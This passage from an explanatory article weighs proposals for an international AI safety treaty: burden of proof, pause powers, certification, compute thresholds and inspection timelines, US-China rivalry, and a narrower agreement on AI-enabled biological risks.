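The parties would therefore have to settle who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two answers. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove a model is dangerous, and wants tests that would convince a sceptic, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. A dangerous model could go ahead under the first rule while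 researchers were still designing the trial, whereas the second could delay a harmless model for years because nobody knows what adequate evidence would look like.

The network would also need the power to stop a release, which the British and American institutes lack. Each state would have to pass a law letting its own authorities enforce a pause, much as Britain did for the ban on biological weapons. If the American institute outvoted or ignored its partners, they could not halt a training run in Texas. The treaty could borrow a rule from the Chemical Weapons Convention and let an audit proceed unless a large majority objected, which would at least prevent one state from blocking the audit.

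Certification relies on economic pressure, as aviation shows. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had strengthened its regulator. American officials did not have to inspect every Mexican aircraft, and the restriction gave the airlines a reason to want a better regulator.

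Applying the same pressure to AI would be harder. Officials can see where an aircraft has come from, but a customs officer cannot see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Restricting chips would be easier, at least until the excluded state could make its own. Many countries could afford to stop importing AI-based products from a small state, but not from the United States or China, whose developers matter most. Trager and colleagues also leave out military AI, so a state could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

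Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation is stricter than either. Scholefield and colleagues explain that it would allow only a joint international laboratory to train models with more than 10^23 FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors would not have to judge whether a private model was safe, because any private training run above the lower threshold would be a breach. But the treaty would also forbid ordinary commercial work. More than 200 existing models are above the lower threshold, so the parties would have to decide what to do with them and with the businesses that depend on them.

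### A threshold that inspectors can check

Scholefield and colleagues find that proposals for international agreements generally use lower compute thresholds than national laws do. The table shows how many chips it would take, running for 29 days, to reach each threshold they report, assuming each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Threshold | Who proposes or uses it | Chips needed for 29 days | Electrical power |
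|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | Miotti and Wasil | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bilge | 100 | 140 kilowatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | Trager and colleagues | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | PauseAI, a campaign group; also the EU AI Act | 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | California, New York and Illinois | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |

To enforce the lowest threshold, inspectors would have to know what every advanced chip in the world was doing. With a threshold of 10^25, they could concentrate on large data centres, which are hard to hide. A violator could still reach that threshold by running 1,000 chips for 290 days, so even a high threshold requires some control over smaller clusters. But a slow secret project gives inspectors more time to discover it, and its model may be out of date by the time it is ready.

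The safety argument for lower thresholds is that smaller training runs become more dangerous as training gets more efficient. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Each reduction would make verification harder, and states that had accepted inspections at ten large sites might not accept them at a thousand small ones.

Inspectors also have to detect a breach before the state can benefit from it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear material, aims to detect within about a month if a state diverts enough separated plutonium for a bomb, because the state could use it soon afterwards. If a state could train a forbidden model in 29 days, inspectors who read the chips' records every week could catch it during training, but it could finish before a yearly visit. Finding the model afterwards would be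 less useful than finding leftover nerve agent, which inspectors can destroy, because they could never be sure they had deleted every copy of the model.

### Whether rivals can agree

Many experts doubt that the United States and China will accept anything like these treaties. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, argued that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If so, China has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead, and the United States fears that limits would let China overtake it. Trump has said he doesn't mind guardrails but doesn't want to put the United States in a "deep second position", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to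 discuss AI safety* (2026).

In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's position commits China to little while the United States refuses, so it doesn't show that China would admit inspectors to its data centres.

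Governments are organising around the rivalry between the United States and China. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. China's foreign ministry objected to exclusive "small circles", according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架，中方：不應在AI領域搞「小圈子」* (2026). A group formed to keep technology from China is a poor starting point for an agreement that China must sign, although its members already cooperate on chips and could in theory form the core of a certification scheme. The division is not complete, because within days of signing the declaration Australia also agreed to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*.

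Rivalry has not always prevented arms control. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They eliminated nearly 2,700 of them, and each side's inspectors monitored the other. It helped that both governments wanted the missiles gone and that missiles are large enough to count. Rival governments today have not yet agreed that any kind of AI model is too dangerous to build, and they cannot yet count each other's training runs.

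Governments could start with a narrower agreement. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell an underground test from an earthquake. So they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the arms race. The two superpowers carried out more tests after 1963, nearly all underground, than they had before. Solving part of a problem through a narrow agreement can also remove the public pressure to solve the rest.

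Preventing AI from helping people make biological weapons is a plausible subject for a narrow international agreement, because neither party would gain from a pandemic started by terrorists. In December 2025, organisations from the United States, China, Russia and elsewhere endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). They included the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and St Petersburg State University. Under the recommendations, each government would name a technical contact for AI and biology, share information about threats, and require checks on DNA orders and benchtop DNA synthesisers. A scientific body would also advise members of the Biological Weapons Convention on AI.

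None of these organisations can commit its government, and the text recommends that states "investigate" international agreements rather than sign a particular one. Its measures differ in how much cooperation a state would need from a rival to verify them. A state can check on its own whether the other side has named a contact who answers. It can test a foreign DNA supplier by placing a mock order, if both governments have agreed to allow this. Testing whether a foreign company's unreleased model gives dangerous advice would require access that neither government has offered.

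Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could agree there on what counts as an AI incident, name the offices at each end of the channel and schedule regular drills, all without showing each other any chips or models.
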